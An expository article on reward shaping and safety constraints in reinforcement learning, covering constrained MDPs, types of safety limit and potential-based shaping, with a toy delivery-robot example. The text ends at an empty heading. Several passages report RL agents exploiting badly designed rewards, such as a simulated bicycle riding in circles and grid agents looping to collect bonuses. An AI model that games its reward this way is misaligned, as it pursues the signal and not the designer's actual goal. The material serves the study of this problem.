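# Reward Shaping and Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning

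## Rewards, policies and the kinds of safety requirement

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a designer defines a numerical reward and a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total. Researchers have applied it to games, robots, data-centre cooling, medical treatment and the fine-tuning of language models.

Reward shaping is the practice of adding extra terms to the reward during training, most often to make learning faster. Someone training a robot to leave a maze might give it a small reward for each step towards the exit, in addition to the reward for getting out. A safety constraint is a condition that the robot's behaviour must meet, even if breaking it would earn more reward. The two are easy to confuse. Taking fifty points off for every collision changes the reward, so it counts as shaping in the wide sense, but it also resembles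 a rule against collisions. Whether the penalty works as a rule depends on what the rule requires, and "be safe" can mean several different rules.

### The Markov decision process

The standard mathematical model of such a learning problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, describes it as a loop between an agent, which learns and decides, and an environment, which is everything outside the agent. At each step the agent observes a state and picks an action. One step later it receives a reward, always a single number, and enters a new state. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities of each next state and reward given the present state and action. "Markov" means that, once the present state and action are given, earlier history doesn't affect those probabilities.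 Sutton and Barto treat this as a condition on the description of the state, which must include everything about the past that matters for the future.

A policy, written π, is a rule for acting: for each state it gives the probability of each action. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state. The return is the sum of the rewards from some point onwards, usually with later rewards counting for less:

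G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Kevin Murphy's overview, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), illustrates its effect. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the agent does slightly better by reaching the reward sooner. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when the interaction never ends. If the number of steps is fixed and known in advance, γ can be 1.

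The value function V^π(s) is the expected return from state s onwards under policy π, and an optimal policy is one with the highest value. *Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that a standard MDP always has a deterministic policy with the highest possible value in every state, so an agent that only has to maximise reward never needs a randomised policy.

The reward hypothesis, as Sutton and Barto state it, is that everything we mean by goals and purposes comes down to maximising the expected sum of one numerical signal. They also advise that the reward should convey what the designer wants and leave the agent to work out how to achieve it. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces, for example, might learn to capture them and lose the game. A limit on injuries is part of what the designer wants, but it is a threshold, and a sum to maximise has no obvious place for one.

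### A delivery robot

A small artificial example makes the definitions concrete. Its numbers come from no real robot and serve only as an illustration.

A robot has to deliver a parcel. From the start, S, it can enter a corridor, C, or a detour, D, and it receives no reward for this first step. The corridor leads with probability 0.9 to G, where the parcel has arrived and nobody is hurt, and with probability 0.1 to X, where the parcel has arrived but the robot has injured someone on the way. The reward for delivery through the corridor is 10 in both cases. The detour always leads to G, with a reward of 6. Both G and X end the episode, so every episode has two steps, and there is no discounting.

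The robot has one real decision, at S. A policy therefore comes down to a single number p, the probability of entering the corridor, and its expected return is

10p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 4p.

This is highest at p = 1, so the optimal policy takes the corridor every time. It earns 10 and injures someone in one delivery out of ten on average. This happens because the reward does not account for injuries, not because of a malfunction.

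### A separate cost and a budget

A constrained MDP keeps harm in its own account. Alongside the reward there is a second signal, the cost, which measures harm or exposure to harm at each step, and there is a budget d for it. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the version for episodes of fixed length:

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d,

where J_r is the expected total reward of an episode and J_c its expected total cost. The policies that meet the condition are the feasible ones, and the optimal policy is the best among them.

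In the delivery example, arriving at X has cost 1 and everything else has cost 0. The expected cost is 0.1 for the corridor, 0 for the detour, and 0.1p for a robot that takes the corridor with probability p. With a budget of 0.04 injuries per delivery, the feasible policies are those with p at most 0.4. Raising the corridor's reward from 10 to 10,000 would not change which policies are feasible, because the calculation doesn't use reward.

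With a budget, a deterministic policy may also no longer be optimal. An optimal policy for a constrained MDP may have to randomise to meet its limits exactly, as *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) notes, following Eitan Altman's 1999 monograph on the subject.

### Four limits that sound alike

"At most 0.04" is still ambiguous because it could limit several different quantities. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) count seven common formulations in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Four requirements matter most here.

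The budget in the constrained MDP above limits **expected cost**, which is an average over all the episodes that a policy might produce, so any single episode may go well over it. A robot with p = 0.4 meets a budget of 0.04, but a delivery in which it hurts somebody has a cost of 1, twenty-five times the budget. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) criticizes most safe reinforcement learning for this reason, arguing that even the optimal solution to the averaged problem can satisfy the constraint while individual runs violate the condition that the designer cared about.

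A limit on the **probability of a violation** restricts how often anything goes wrong, regardless of how much. In the delivery example, it is equivalent to the limit on expected cost because a delivery injures at most one person. The two limits can differ in longer episodes. Suppose the robot works whole shifts, and it injures ten people in one shift out of a hundred and nobody in the rest. The probability of an injury during a shift is 0.01 and the expected number of injuries is 0.1, so the robot meets a limit of 0.04 on the probability but exceeds a limit of 0.04 on the expected number.

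The reverse cannot happen, provided that the cost counts violations one by one. Wachi and colleagues give the inequality, which follows from adding up the probabilities of a violation at each step:

P(at least one violation) ≤ E(number of violations).

A limit on the expected count is therefore a cautious substitute for a limit on the probability. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this relation to build a cost function. To keep the probability of a violation below δ over time steps 0 to T, each unsafe state gets a cost of 1 − δ/(T + 1) and each safe state a cost of −δ/(T + 1). Without discounting, the total cost is the number of unsafe steps minus δ, so keeping its expectation at or below zero keeps both the expected number of unsafe steps and the probability of a violation at or below δ. Discounting introduces a small error, which shrinks as γ approaches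 1. The paper notes that the two conditions are not equivalent. Some policies with an acceptable probability of violation fail the cost condition, as in the example of the robot with one terrible shift.

A limit on accumulated cost **in every run**, rather than on average, requires the total to stay within the budget with probability 1. This suits harm that builds up in small amounts, such as minutes of exposure to radiation, where a machine may use its allowance each day and must then stop. It suits the delivery robot less well, because no per-run budget can express a limit of four injuries in a hundred deliveries. An injury has a cost of 1, so a per-run budget of 0.04 forbids the corridor altogether, as a budget of 0 would, while a budget of 1 lets the robot take the corridor every time.

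Finally, a requirement may **ban** the agent from ever entering certain states. Kushwaha and colleagues give examples from engineering, such as limits on the torque on a robot's joint or the pressure in a chemical plant, where a single breach can do lasting damage. A ban is a hard constraint, which the agent may never violate however much reward it would gain. For the delivery robot, a ban on X amounts to a ban on C, because no action available in the corridor avoids the risk.

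The term "state constraint" can be misleading. Wachi and colleagues use it for a limit on the expected discounted number of visits to unsafe states, which is a ban only when the limit is zero. If the cost counts visits to the banned states, all four requirements are equivalent at a limit of zero, because a quantity that is never negative and averages zero must be zero in every run, except with probability zero. They differ once the designer tolerates some harm.

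### During training, or only afterwards

The formulas above don't specify whether the limit applies while the robot is learning by trial and error. Each of the four requirements can apply from the first training episode or only to the finished policy. Wachi and colleagues say the choice depends on the application, and they record what the algorithms in their survey guarantee. The counts below cover the algorithms that learn by interacting with the environment.

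| Requirement | Condition on the policy | Algorithms with a safety guarantee during training |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on expected cost | E(total cost) ≤ d | 1 of 18 |
| Limit on the probability of a violation | P(any violation) ≤ δ | 4 of 4 |
| Limit on cost in every run | P(total cost ≤ d) = 1 | 0 of 2 |
| Ban on certain states | P(ever entering one) = 0 | 9 of 10 |

The last row counts algorithms for a slightly wider condition, a cap on the cost of every step. The cap acts as a ban on forbidden states when entering one costs more than the cap.

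In current practice, guarantees for limits on expected cost and on each run's total mostly apply only to the finished policy, while guarantees for bans and probability limits usually cover training as well. The numbers are small outside the first row, and each guarantee holds only under its assumptions. For instance, one of the four methods for probability limits assumes that the system's dynamics are linear and that the designer already knows them.

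This division is not mathematically necessary. Vignola and colleagues require the expected cost to stay within budget in every training episode. Nobody can certify a policy as safe without some prior knowledge of how the environment behaves, so their method starts from a model with a known bound on its error. It also needs at least one policy that stays within budget under every version of the environment that the model allows. Even then, the guarantee holds only with high probability, and it applies to the expected cost, so a single episode can still exceed the budget.

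The delivery robot shows why prior knowledge is hard to avoid. If the robot has to learn that the corridor is dangerous by entering it, a hundred trials will injure ten people on average. If a ban is in force during training, the robot can never make those trials, and its designer must know about the corridor beforehand. Training in a simulator or from existing records can avoid trials in the real corridor. Wachi and colleagues call learning from existing records inherently safe during training because the agent does not act in the world while it learns. The finished policy must still meet the limit once the robot is in use.

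### Where the requirement sits

A designer can build a safety requirement into the reward. The simplest method is to subtract a penalty for each violation. The delivery robot, for example, might lose 20 points for each injury. The agent then weighs injuries against other rewards. Kushwaha and colleagues observe that this approach requires tuning the weights and does not by itself guarantee that the agent satisfies the constraint. Potential-based shaping also works through the reward. It adds the term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) when the agent moves from state s to state s′, where Φ assigns a number to each state.

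The requirement can instead be a constraint in the optimisation problem, as in the constrained MDP. The designer specifies a limit but no penalty for exceeding it. Policies that exceed the limit are excluded, however much reward they earn. The learning algorithm still has to find a policy within the limit, and may exceed the limit while learning.

The last place to enforce a safety requirement is between the agent's choice of an action and its execution. A shield is a component that blocks or replaces an unsafe action before the robot carries it out. In the example, it could be a locked door across the corridor, or software that turns every command to enter C into a command to enter D. The robot will then take the detour however highly the learned policy rates the corridor. To build a shield, the designer has to know in advance which actions are dangerous.

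The reward is the most convenient of these places, since every reinforcement learning algorithm already accepts a reward, and a designer can change it without changing the algorithm or the robot. The delivery robot's present reward sends it down the corridor every time. Can a different reward make it respect a limit of 0.04 injuries per delivery, or of none?

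## Potential-based shaping and the policy-invariance theorem

Potential-based shaping is the best-understood way to add to a reward without changing the task. It grew out of concern about slow learning in the many tasks where rewards are sparse, meaning that they arrive rarely and late. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that earns nothing until it has reached for an object, grasped it and put it in the right place. A learner that starts with random movements may take a very long time to do all this by accident, and until then the reward provides no basis for preferring one policy to another.

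Shaping takes its name from animal training. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues) recounts how B. F. Skinner got a rat to push a lever by first rewarding any movement towards it. The same method can go badly wrong with a program. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point, because it collected the reward on part of every lap.

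Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduce the problem to a row of four places with a goal at the end. Each move gives a reward of −1, except the last move, into the goal, which gives 100. Suppose we add a bonus of 3 for every move towards the goal. A step forward then gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so each round trip gives a total of 1, and an agent that keeps moving back and forth will eventually collect more than it could by finishing. Subtracting 3 for every move away from the goal fixes this, because a round trip then gives −2, as it did without the bonus.

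### The theorem

Potential-based shaping extends this bookkeeping to any set of states. Its extra reward, with Φ(s) as the potential of state s, is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In the row of four places, the potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9 produce a bonus of 3 for each step forward and a penalty of 3 for each step back.

Let M be the original decision process and M′ the same process with F added to its reward. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved a result in two directions:

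- **Sufficiency.** If F has the potential form, every optimal policy of M′ is also optimal in M, and every optimal policy of M is optimal in M′.
- **Necessity.** If F has any other form, it may make a suboptimal policy look best, unless one assumes something further about the environment.

Multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant is also harmless, and the theorem allows for it separately.

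### Why every return shifts by the same amount

Take any path s₀, s₁, …, s_T. The extra rewards along it, discounted in the usual way, add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))].

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁). The second also contributes +γ²Φ(s₂), which the third removes, and so on down the line. Only the two ends survive:

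γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the task goes on for ever, γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, then the first of these terms shrinks to zero as T grows. If the task comes in episodes, the usual convention sets Φ to zero at every terminal state, which removes the term at once. (A non-zero potential there can leave a remainder that depends on how the episode ended.) Either way the total is −Φ(s₀), whatever route the agent took. Averaging over all the paths that a policy π might produce gives

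V′^π(s) = V^π(s) − Φ(s),

where V′ is the value in M′. The amount subtracted depends on the starting state and not on the policy. If one policy was better than another by 4 points, it is still better by 4 points. That covers more than the optimum: as Klassen remarks, near-optimal policies stay near-optimal too.

As a check, suppose the delivery robot's start S has a potential of 5, the corridor C has 2, the detour D has 8, and both endings have 0. A trip through the corridor then earns 2 − 5 = −3 on the first step and 10 − 2 = 8 on the second, for a total of 5. The detour earns 8 − 5 = 3 and then 6 − 8 = −2, for a total of 1. Both totals are 5 points lower than before, so the corridor is still ahead by 4, even though the detour has the higher potential.

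The same shift appears in the values of single actions. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. In M′ the agent collects the ordinary reward r, the shaping term, and the discounted value of the next state:

Q′(s, a) = E[r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γV′(s′)].

Replacing V′(s′) with V(s′) − Φ(s′) cancels γΦ(s′) and leaves

Q′(s, a) = E[r + γV(s′)] − Φ(s) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

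Every action available in s loses the same number, so the best action remains the best.

Potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged but changes when information arrives. Suppose the designer knew the best achievable value of every state and used it as the potential. For the delivery robot, the potential would be 10 at S, 10 at C and 6 at D. Entering the corridor would then earn 0 and entering the detour would earn −4, while the second step would earn 0 on either route. The robot would learn from its first step what it would otherwise learn only at the end of the trip.

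Designers don't know these values in advance, so they approximate them. Klassen describes one of the 1999 experiments, which used a grid where each move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction. Each step gave a reward of −1. The potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, a rough estimate of the total reward still to come.

### What necessity rules out

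The second half of the theorem guarantees only that, for each bonus outside the potential form, there is some environment in which the optimum changes. The same bonus may leave the optimum unchanged in other environments.

A small example shows why. Suppose an environment has two routes from a state s₁ to the end of the episode, one direct and one through s₂. With a bonus F(s, s′), the direct route collects F(s₁, end) and the longer one collects F(s₁, s₂) + γF(s₂, end). Suppose the longer route's total bonus is larger by k. The task's own rewards can be chosen so that the direct route is better by k/2. Adding the bonus then makes the longer route better by k/2, so the optimal policy changes. If the direct route's bonus is larger instead, the same construction works with the routes swapped.

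A bonus can escape this only if the two totals agree for every choice of s₁ and s₂. Write Φ(s) for −F(s, end), and agreement becomes

F(s₁, s₂) = γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁),

which is the potential form again. Bonuses that also depend on the action fail more simply. If two actions lead from one state to the same next state and earn different bonuses, some choice of task reward makes the less favoured action the better one.

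This argument chooses the environment after the bonus is fixed. A designer who already knows the environment can sometimes use a bonus that is not potential-based without changing the optimal policy. Suppose the delivery robot gets 3 points for entering the detour and never loses them. No potential that is zero at the terminal states produces this bonus, yet the corridor still earns more than the detour, 10 points to 9. If the corridor had earned 8, the same bonus would have made the detour the better route. Harutyunyan and colleagues note in a footnote that the potential form is necessary when the designer knows nothing about the environment's transition dynamics.

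### Shaping as a first guess

Four years after the theorem, Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed what shaping amounts to inside a common learning algorithm. Q-learning keeps a table with an estimate of Q(s, a) for every state and action. After each experience, it computes an error,

r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a),

where the maximum runs over the actions available in s′, and moves the entry for (s, a) by a fraction of that error.

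Imagine two such learners, A and B, that go through the same experiences. A receives the shaping rewards. B doesn't, but each entry in B's table starts higher than A's by Φ(s). As long as that gap holds, B's error is

r + γΦ(s′) + γ max Q_A(s′, ·) − Φ(s) − Q_A(s, a).

This is also A's error, because the two potentials in B's table are the two that A receives as a reward. Both tables therefore move by the same amount, so the gap between them does not change, and the same argument applies to the next experience.

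The gap is the same for all actions in a state, so it doesn't affect a learner whose choices depend only on the differences between action values. A and B therefore behave identically under the greedy rule, which takes the action with the highest value, and under the two most popular exploration rules: ε-greedy, which usually takes the best action but occasionally a random one, and softmax, which chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. A potential is thus a first guess at how good each state is, which the learner corrects from experience.

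Wiewiora concluded that, with a finite table of states, one can set the table's starting values instead of shaping the reward. He also warned that in a task with a goal to reach, starting values below the true ones can lead to a search that takes time exponential in the number of states and actions, whereas optimistic values keep the search polynomial if the environment is deterministic. The proof covers Q-learning with a table and extends to related methods such as Sarsa, which uses the value of the next action taken in place of the maximum value. Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming the equivalence for neural networks, or for learners whose choices depend on the absolute size of the values.

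### Potentials that change, and potentials for actions

A designer may want to revise the potential as the learner improves. The early proofs assumed that each state's potential stays fixed, and Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, removed that assumption. Their extra reward for the step from time t to time t + 1 is

γΦ_(t+1)(s′) − Φ_t(s).

The shaping reward uses a state's potential at the time the agent arrives, and the next step subtracts that same value when the agent leaves. The intermediate terms cancel as before, leaving −Φ₀(s₀) plus an end term. For the end term to drop out, the potentials must stay bounded over time or, in episodic tasks, the terminal potential must be fixed at zero or some other value that doesn't depend on the agent's actions. When several agents learn together, the shaping also preserves the Nash equilibria, the combinations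 of policies in which no agent gains by changing only its own policy.

The pairing is easy to break in practice. Many systems store old experiences and train on them repeatedly. If the program recomputes the arrival potential with the newest Φ but keeps the old departure potential, the terms no longer cancel and the guarantee no longer holds. Recomputing both is sound at any given moment because it amounts to ordinary shaping with a fixed potential, but the learner faces a slightly different problem each time Φ is revised. Bahrpeyma adds that when the potential depends on the learner's own internals, such as its current value estimates, the invariance holds only for an enlarged process whose state includes those internals, and does not follow for the original environment.

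Other designers want to give advice about actions. In 2003 Wiewiora, together with Garrison Cottrell and Charles Elkan, let the potential depend on the action as well, with the extra reward γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), where a′ is the agent's next action. The sum still collapses, but what remains now differs from one action to another:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a).

Picking the action with the highest Q′ is therefore no longer reliable. Suppose the delivery robot's potential at S is 5 for entering the corridor and 0 for entering the detour. The shaped values are then 10 − 5 = 5 and 6 − 0 = 6, so a greedy robot takes the detour, even though the corridor has the higher value under the task reward. Adding Φ(s, a) back when choosing an action restores the original values of 10 and 6. An engineer who uses this kind of shaping without also changing the action-selection rule may end up with a different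 optimum.

### Turning any reward into a potential

Experts rarely think in terms of potentials, and advice expressed as a potential can cancel out. Suppose an expert wants to encourage the same action in two states and gives it a potential of 1 in both. If the agent takes that action in the first state, moves to the second and takes it again, the shaping reward for the first step is the difference between the two potentials, which is zero (ignoring discounting). In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a method that lets the expert specify any bonus R† directly and has the program find the potential.

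Their program learns a second value function, Φ(s, a), alongside the main one, using −R† as its reward. Once Φ has settled for a given policy, it satisfies, on average,

Φ(s, a) = −R†(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′),

and rearranging gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = R†(s, a). The shaping reward then equals the expert's bonus in expectation. Since Φ changes during learning and depends on actions, the method combines both extensions. Harutyunyan and colleagues calculated that the shaped values would differ from the true ones by Φ₀(s, a), the starting potential. If every Φ₀ is zero, they concluded, the agent needs no correction when it chooses.

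They tested the idea on a 20-by-20 grid with the goal in the bottom right corner and a bonus for every move right or down. An agent that received the bonus directly got worse over 100 episodes because it had found a loop that kept earning the bonus, much like the bicycle's. The agent with the learned potential reached the goal sooner than one with no advice.

The conclusion about Φ₀ was wrong. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, 2020) traced the mistake to where the sum begins. For an agent in state s at time t, the remaining shaping rewards sum to −Φ_t(s, a), the negative of the potential at that moment. The starting potential is the right correction only for the first state and action. After that, Φ_t is generally not zero, and it differs between actions.

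If −Φ is the long-run value of the expert's bonus R†, then Q − Φ is the value of the task plus the value of the bonus. A learner that acts greedily on this sum therefore pursues both, just as if the designer had added R† to the reward without any potentials.

The original experiments had used only helpful advice, so the flaw didn't show. Behboudian and colleagues tried harmful advice on a two-by-two grid, where the agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and the expert gave 1 for moves away from it. Over 50 runs, agents using the 2015 method failed to converge to the optimal policy, and more exploration did not help. Agents that added Φ_t back at action selection did find the optimal policy. But with good advice, the corrected method learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. The potentials grew more negative during training, so the newest potential, added back at selection,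 outweighed the older ones that had shaped the reward. As a result, the agent tended to avoid the actions the expert recommended.

Their alternative, policy-invariant explicit shaping, does not change the reward. The agent learns the task's values as usual and learns Φ separately. It picks the action with the highest Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a), where ξ starts at 1 and falls steadily to 0. The method sped up learning with good advice on the large grid and on a pole-balancing task, and on the small grid the agent recovered from bad advice. The drawback of this invariance is that the advice has no influence by the end of training.

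### Bonuses outside the potential form

In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for bonuses that could stay on throughout training. They studied exploration bonuses, which reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar situations, and tested them on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which points are so rare that an agent may never find any without such a bonus.

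To preserve the optimum, a bonus must keep every optimal action tied for best and every other action worse. Potential-based shaping does this by giving all actions in a state the same total bonus. This is stricter than necessary, because a suboptimal action could receive a different total bonus from an optimal one and still remain worse.

The ADOPS method keeps separate value estimates for the task reward and the bonus. When the agent takes an action, ADOPS compares the action's value under the task reward alone with the current policy's average. If the action is worse than average but the bonus would make it look at least as good, ADOPS lowers the bonus until the action falls just short. If the action is at least as good as average but the bonus would make it look worse, ADOPS raises the bonus to close the gap. Otherwise, it leaves the bonus unchanged.

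This is consistent with the necessity half of the 1999 theorem, which concerns a bonus fixed before anyone knows the environment. ADOPS computes its correction from the values of the environment at hand, so it depends on knowing which actions the task reward favours, which is what the agent is trying to learn. The proof assumes exact values. Forbes and colleagues extend it to estimates by assuming that the errors are bounded and that training never settles on an "unstable" policy. Roughly, a policy is unstable if changing one action in one state gives a policy that is better under any mixture of the two. The potential form preserves the optimum without such assumptions about the learning algorithm.

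The experiments nevertheless show why someone might accept them. An earlier method from the same group added exploration bonuses during an episode and subtracted them at the end, so that their discounted total was zero. With a discount factor of 0.99 and episodes of up to 4,500 steps, cancelling a 1-point bonus from the start of an episode can require a final penalty of about 1/0.99^4500, or more than 10^19 points. Agents trained this way learned to stand still and never scored. A variant that subtracted each bonus one step later did better, but it still scored significantly less than the plain exploration bonus, which offers no guarantee about the optimum.

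Forbes and colleagues adapted explicit shaping to fade out the exploration bonus by the midpoint of training. This method started well but did worse as the bonus approached zero. All the versions of ADOPS finished with higher average scores than the plain bonus. The version with the clearest gain (p = 0.038, with 20 runs of each method) phases in the correction because the correction relies on value estimates that are poor at the start of training.

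## Why policy-invariant shaping cannot state a safety requirement

Policy invariance prevents a badly chosen bonus from changing the optimal policy, but this is a problem when the task reward favours dangerous behaviour. A designer who wants to use extra rewards to keep the delivery robot out of the corridor needs them to change the optimal policy, which policy invariance rules out.

The argument has two premises:

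1. A safety requirement makes a difference only if it excludes some policy that would otherwise be optimal.
2. Policy-invariant shaping leaves every optimal policy optimal.

It follows that policy-invariant shaping cannot exclude the policy that the requirement has to exclude.

The first premise is the more debatable one. Suppose a third route, across a building site, earns 2 and injures someone half the time. A limit of 0.2 injuries per delivery excludes a robot that always takes this route, but a robot that maximises reward would never take it anyway. A designer might still want the limit, in case the robot learns badly or the building site later becomes the most profitable route. Both are good reasons to have a limit, but shaping cannot express one in either case. If the building site became the most profitable route, the invariance theorem would apply to the new rewards too, and the shaped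 robot would go there. If the robot learns badly, shaping can influence which policy it learns, but the shaped reward still contains no limit on injuries.

The second premise is the definition of policy invariance, which potential-based shaping satisfies by the 1999 theorem. In the delivery example, a designer who tries to use a potential as a deterrent therefore leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

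### A charge that comes back

Suppose the designer gives the corridor, C, a potential of −50 and every other state a potential of 0. Entering the corridor then earns Φ(C) − Φ(S) = −50. Leaving it earns 10 for the delivery plus a shaping reward of 0 − Φ(C) = 50.

| Route | First step | Second step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | −50 | 10 + 50 = 60 | 10 |
| Detour | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The robot still takes the corridor. With a potential of −5,000, it would only lose 5,000 points and then get them back. It also gets the same amount back at both endings, so its 50 points are returned even when it has injured someone.

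Discounting doesn't stop the robot from recovering the penalty. With γ = 0.9, entering the corridor gives a shaping reward of 0.9 × (−50) = −45. Leaving one step later gives 50, which is worth 45 when discounted to the time of entry. A robot that stayed in the corridor forever would also recover the penalty, because each step of waiting would give 0.9 × (−50) + 50 = 5, and an endless series of these rewards, starting one step after entry, is worth 45 at the time of entry.

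The refund requires a next step, which the last state of an episode doesn't have. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives this as the reason terminal potentials must be zero. Suppose the designer instead gives a potential of −50 to X, the ending with an injury, and 0 to every other state. One corridor trip in ten then loses 50 points for good, which brings the average return down to 5. The detour still earns 6, so the robot takes it. The change works only because it breaks the invariance, in effect adding a penalty of 50 for each injury.

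### A budget that excludes everything or nothing

The same cancellation can make a safety budget useless. A designer might give every state a danger score, Ψ, and define the cost of a step as the danger it adds, γΨ(s′) − Ψ(s). For the delivery robot, the corridor might have a score of 0.1, the chance of an injury there, and every other state a score of 0. Entering the corridor then has a cost of 0.1, and leaving it has a cost of −0.1. The total is 0, the same as for the detour, so a budget of 0.04 lets the robot take the corridor every time. A budget of −0.01 would exclude both the corridor and the detour.

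The cancellation is the one in the shaping theorem, so under the same conditions the expected total cost is

J_c(π) = −E[Ψ(s₀)],

where s₀ is the start state. The policy π does not appear on the right-hand side. If −E[Ψ(s₀)] is at most the budget d, every policy is feasible, and otherwise none is.

*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) compares potential-based shaping to a conservative force field in physics, where the energy needed for a journey depends only on where it starts and ends. Conversely, the paper proves that, with discounting, a bounded signal must have the potential form if its total is the same on every endless run from a given start state.

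A designer can use the two results to check a proposed cost. If two complete runs from the same start can have different totals, the cost is not of the potential form and passes the check. The original injury cost passes because a trip through the corridor may total 0 or 1. Passing does not guarantee that a cost is usable, since its total can differ between runs and still have the same average under every policy. The danger score is also usable if the designer takes the score itself as the cost, rather than the change in it. A trip through the corridor then has a cost of 0.1 and the detour has a cost of 0, so a budget of 0.04 again limits the robot to the corridor in at most 40% of its deliveries.

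### Shaping inside a constrained MDP

Potential-based shaping can still be useful in safe reinforcement learning, provided that something else states the requirement. In a constrained MDP, the budget does this. Adding potential-based shaping to the reward gives

J_r′(π) = J_r(π) − E[Φ(s₀)] and J_c′(π) = J_c(π).

The feasible policies are the same as before (second equation), and their returns all change by the same amount (first equation), so the best feasible policy is also the same. With a budget of 0.04, the delivery robot does best to take the corridor with probability 0.4, for an expected return of 7.6. The refunded charge of 50 changes neither that probability nor the return.

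Berducci and Grosu (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, state this result as a corollary and base a method on it. In their main example, a cart must carry a pole along a track to a target, passing under a hanging obstacle. The pole must never fall or hit the obstacle, and the cart must stay within its limits. Each of these three requirements has its own budget and a cost equal to 1 when it is violated. The designer also wants the cart to reach the target and to keep the pole comfortably upright as often as possible. Berducci and Grosu build the potential from these two goals only and handle safety through the budgets.

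The comfort requirement shows why the potential form is needed. The cart has to tilt the pole to get it under the obstacle, so with an ordinary bonus for an upright pole, the cart could earn more reward by staying on the near side. A potential can't change the best policy in this way, as long as it gives no lasting reward or penalty when the episode ends.

Berducci and Grosu justify the corollary by noting that their shaping function is a potential and citing earlier results. Preserving the optimum would not be enough on its own, because the best policy within a budget is often not the best policy overall. Suppose the delivery robot has a third route that is harmless and earns 5, and the designer adds a bonus of 2 for taking it. The corridor, at 10, is still the best route overall. But if the budget allows no injuries, the bonus changes the best choice from the detour, at 6, to the third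 route, now at 7. Potential-based shaping avoids this problem because it shifts the return of every policy equally, including policies far from optimal.

The same reasoning applies when an agent has several separate rewards. Mannion, Devlin and colleagues (2017) proved in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that shaping each reward with its own potential leaves the set of Pareto-optimal policies unchanged. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another.

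The same group tested the result in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping Preserves Pareto Optimal Policies* (2017). A simulated submarine had to reach one of ten treasures, and its two objectives were to be quick and to find a valuable treasure. The best policy for each treasure was Pareto-optimal. One agent had a helpful potential, a second had a deliberately misleading one, and a third had none. The researchers trained each agent with 100 weightings of the two objectives. By 1,200 episodes, all three agents had found all ten policies, though the helpful potential sped up learning and the misleading one slowed it.

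A constrained MDP also has two signals, the reward and the cost. On a graph with expected cost on one axis and expected reward on the other, each policy is a point. Shaping the two signals moves all the points the same distance in the same direction, so their relative positions do not change. The budget is a line on this graph that stays in place unless the designer moves it.

A designer may well want to shape the cost. Injuries are rare, so a cost that counts injuries can be as sparse as any reward. Let the new cost be c + γΨ(s′) − Ψ(s), where c is the original cost and Ψ is zero at the end of an episode. The usual cancellation gives

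J_c′(π) = J_c(π) − E[Ψ(s₀)].

Subtracting E[Ψ(s₀)] from both sides of the original condition, J_c(π) ≤ d, turns it into

J_c′(π) ≤ d − E[Ψ(s₀)].

The two conditions have the same feasible policies, so shaping the cost is harmless if the designer lowers the budget by the expected potential of the start state. (If that potential is negative, the budget goes up.)

For the delivery robot, let Ψ be 0.1 at the start and in the corridor, and 0 everywhere else. Choosing the detour now has an immediate cost of −0.1, and choosing the corridor has a cost of 0. The expected cost of the second step is 0 by either route, so the robot learns the average risk of its choice immediately. If it enters the corridor with probability p, its expected shaped cost is −0.1(1 − p). The budget drops from 0.04 to −0.06, and the condition again gives p ≤ 0.4. If the designer forgets to change the budget, every policy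 meets it, and the robot takes the corridor every time.

The same adjustment works for a limit on the total cost of each episode, provided that each episode's limit goes down by the potential of its own start state. It does not work for a limit on the cost of single steps or on the running total partway through an episode, because the shaped total contains the potential of the current state until the episode ends.

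### When the optimum is already safe, or tied

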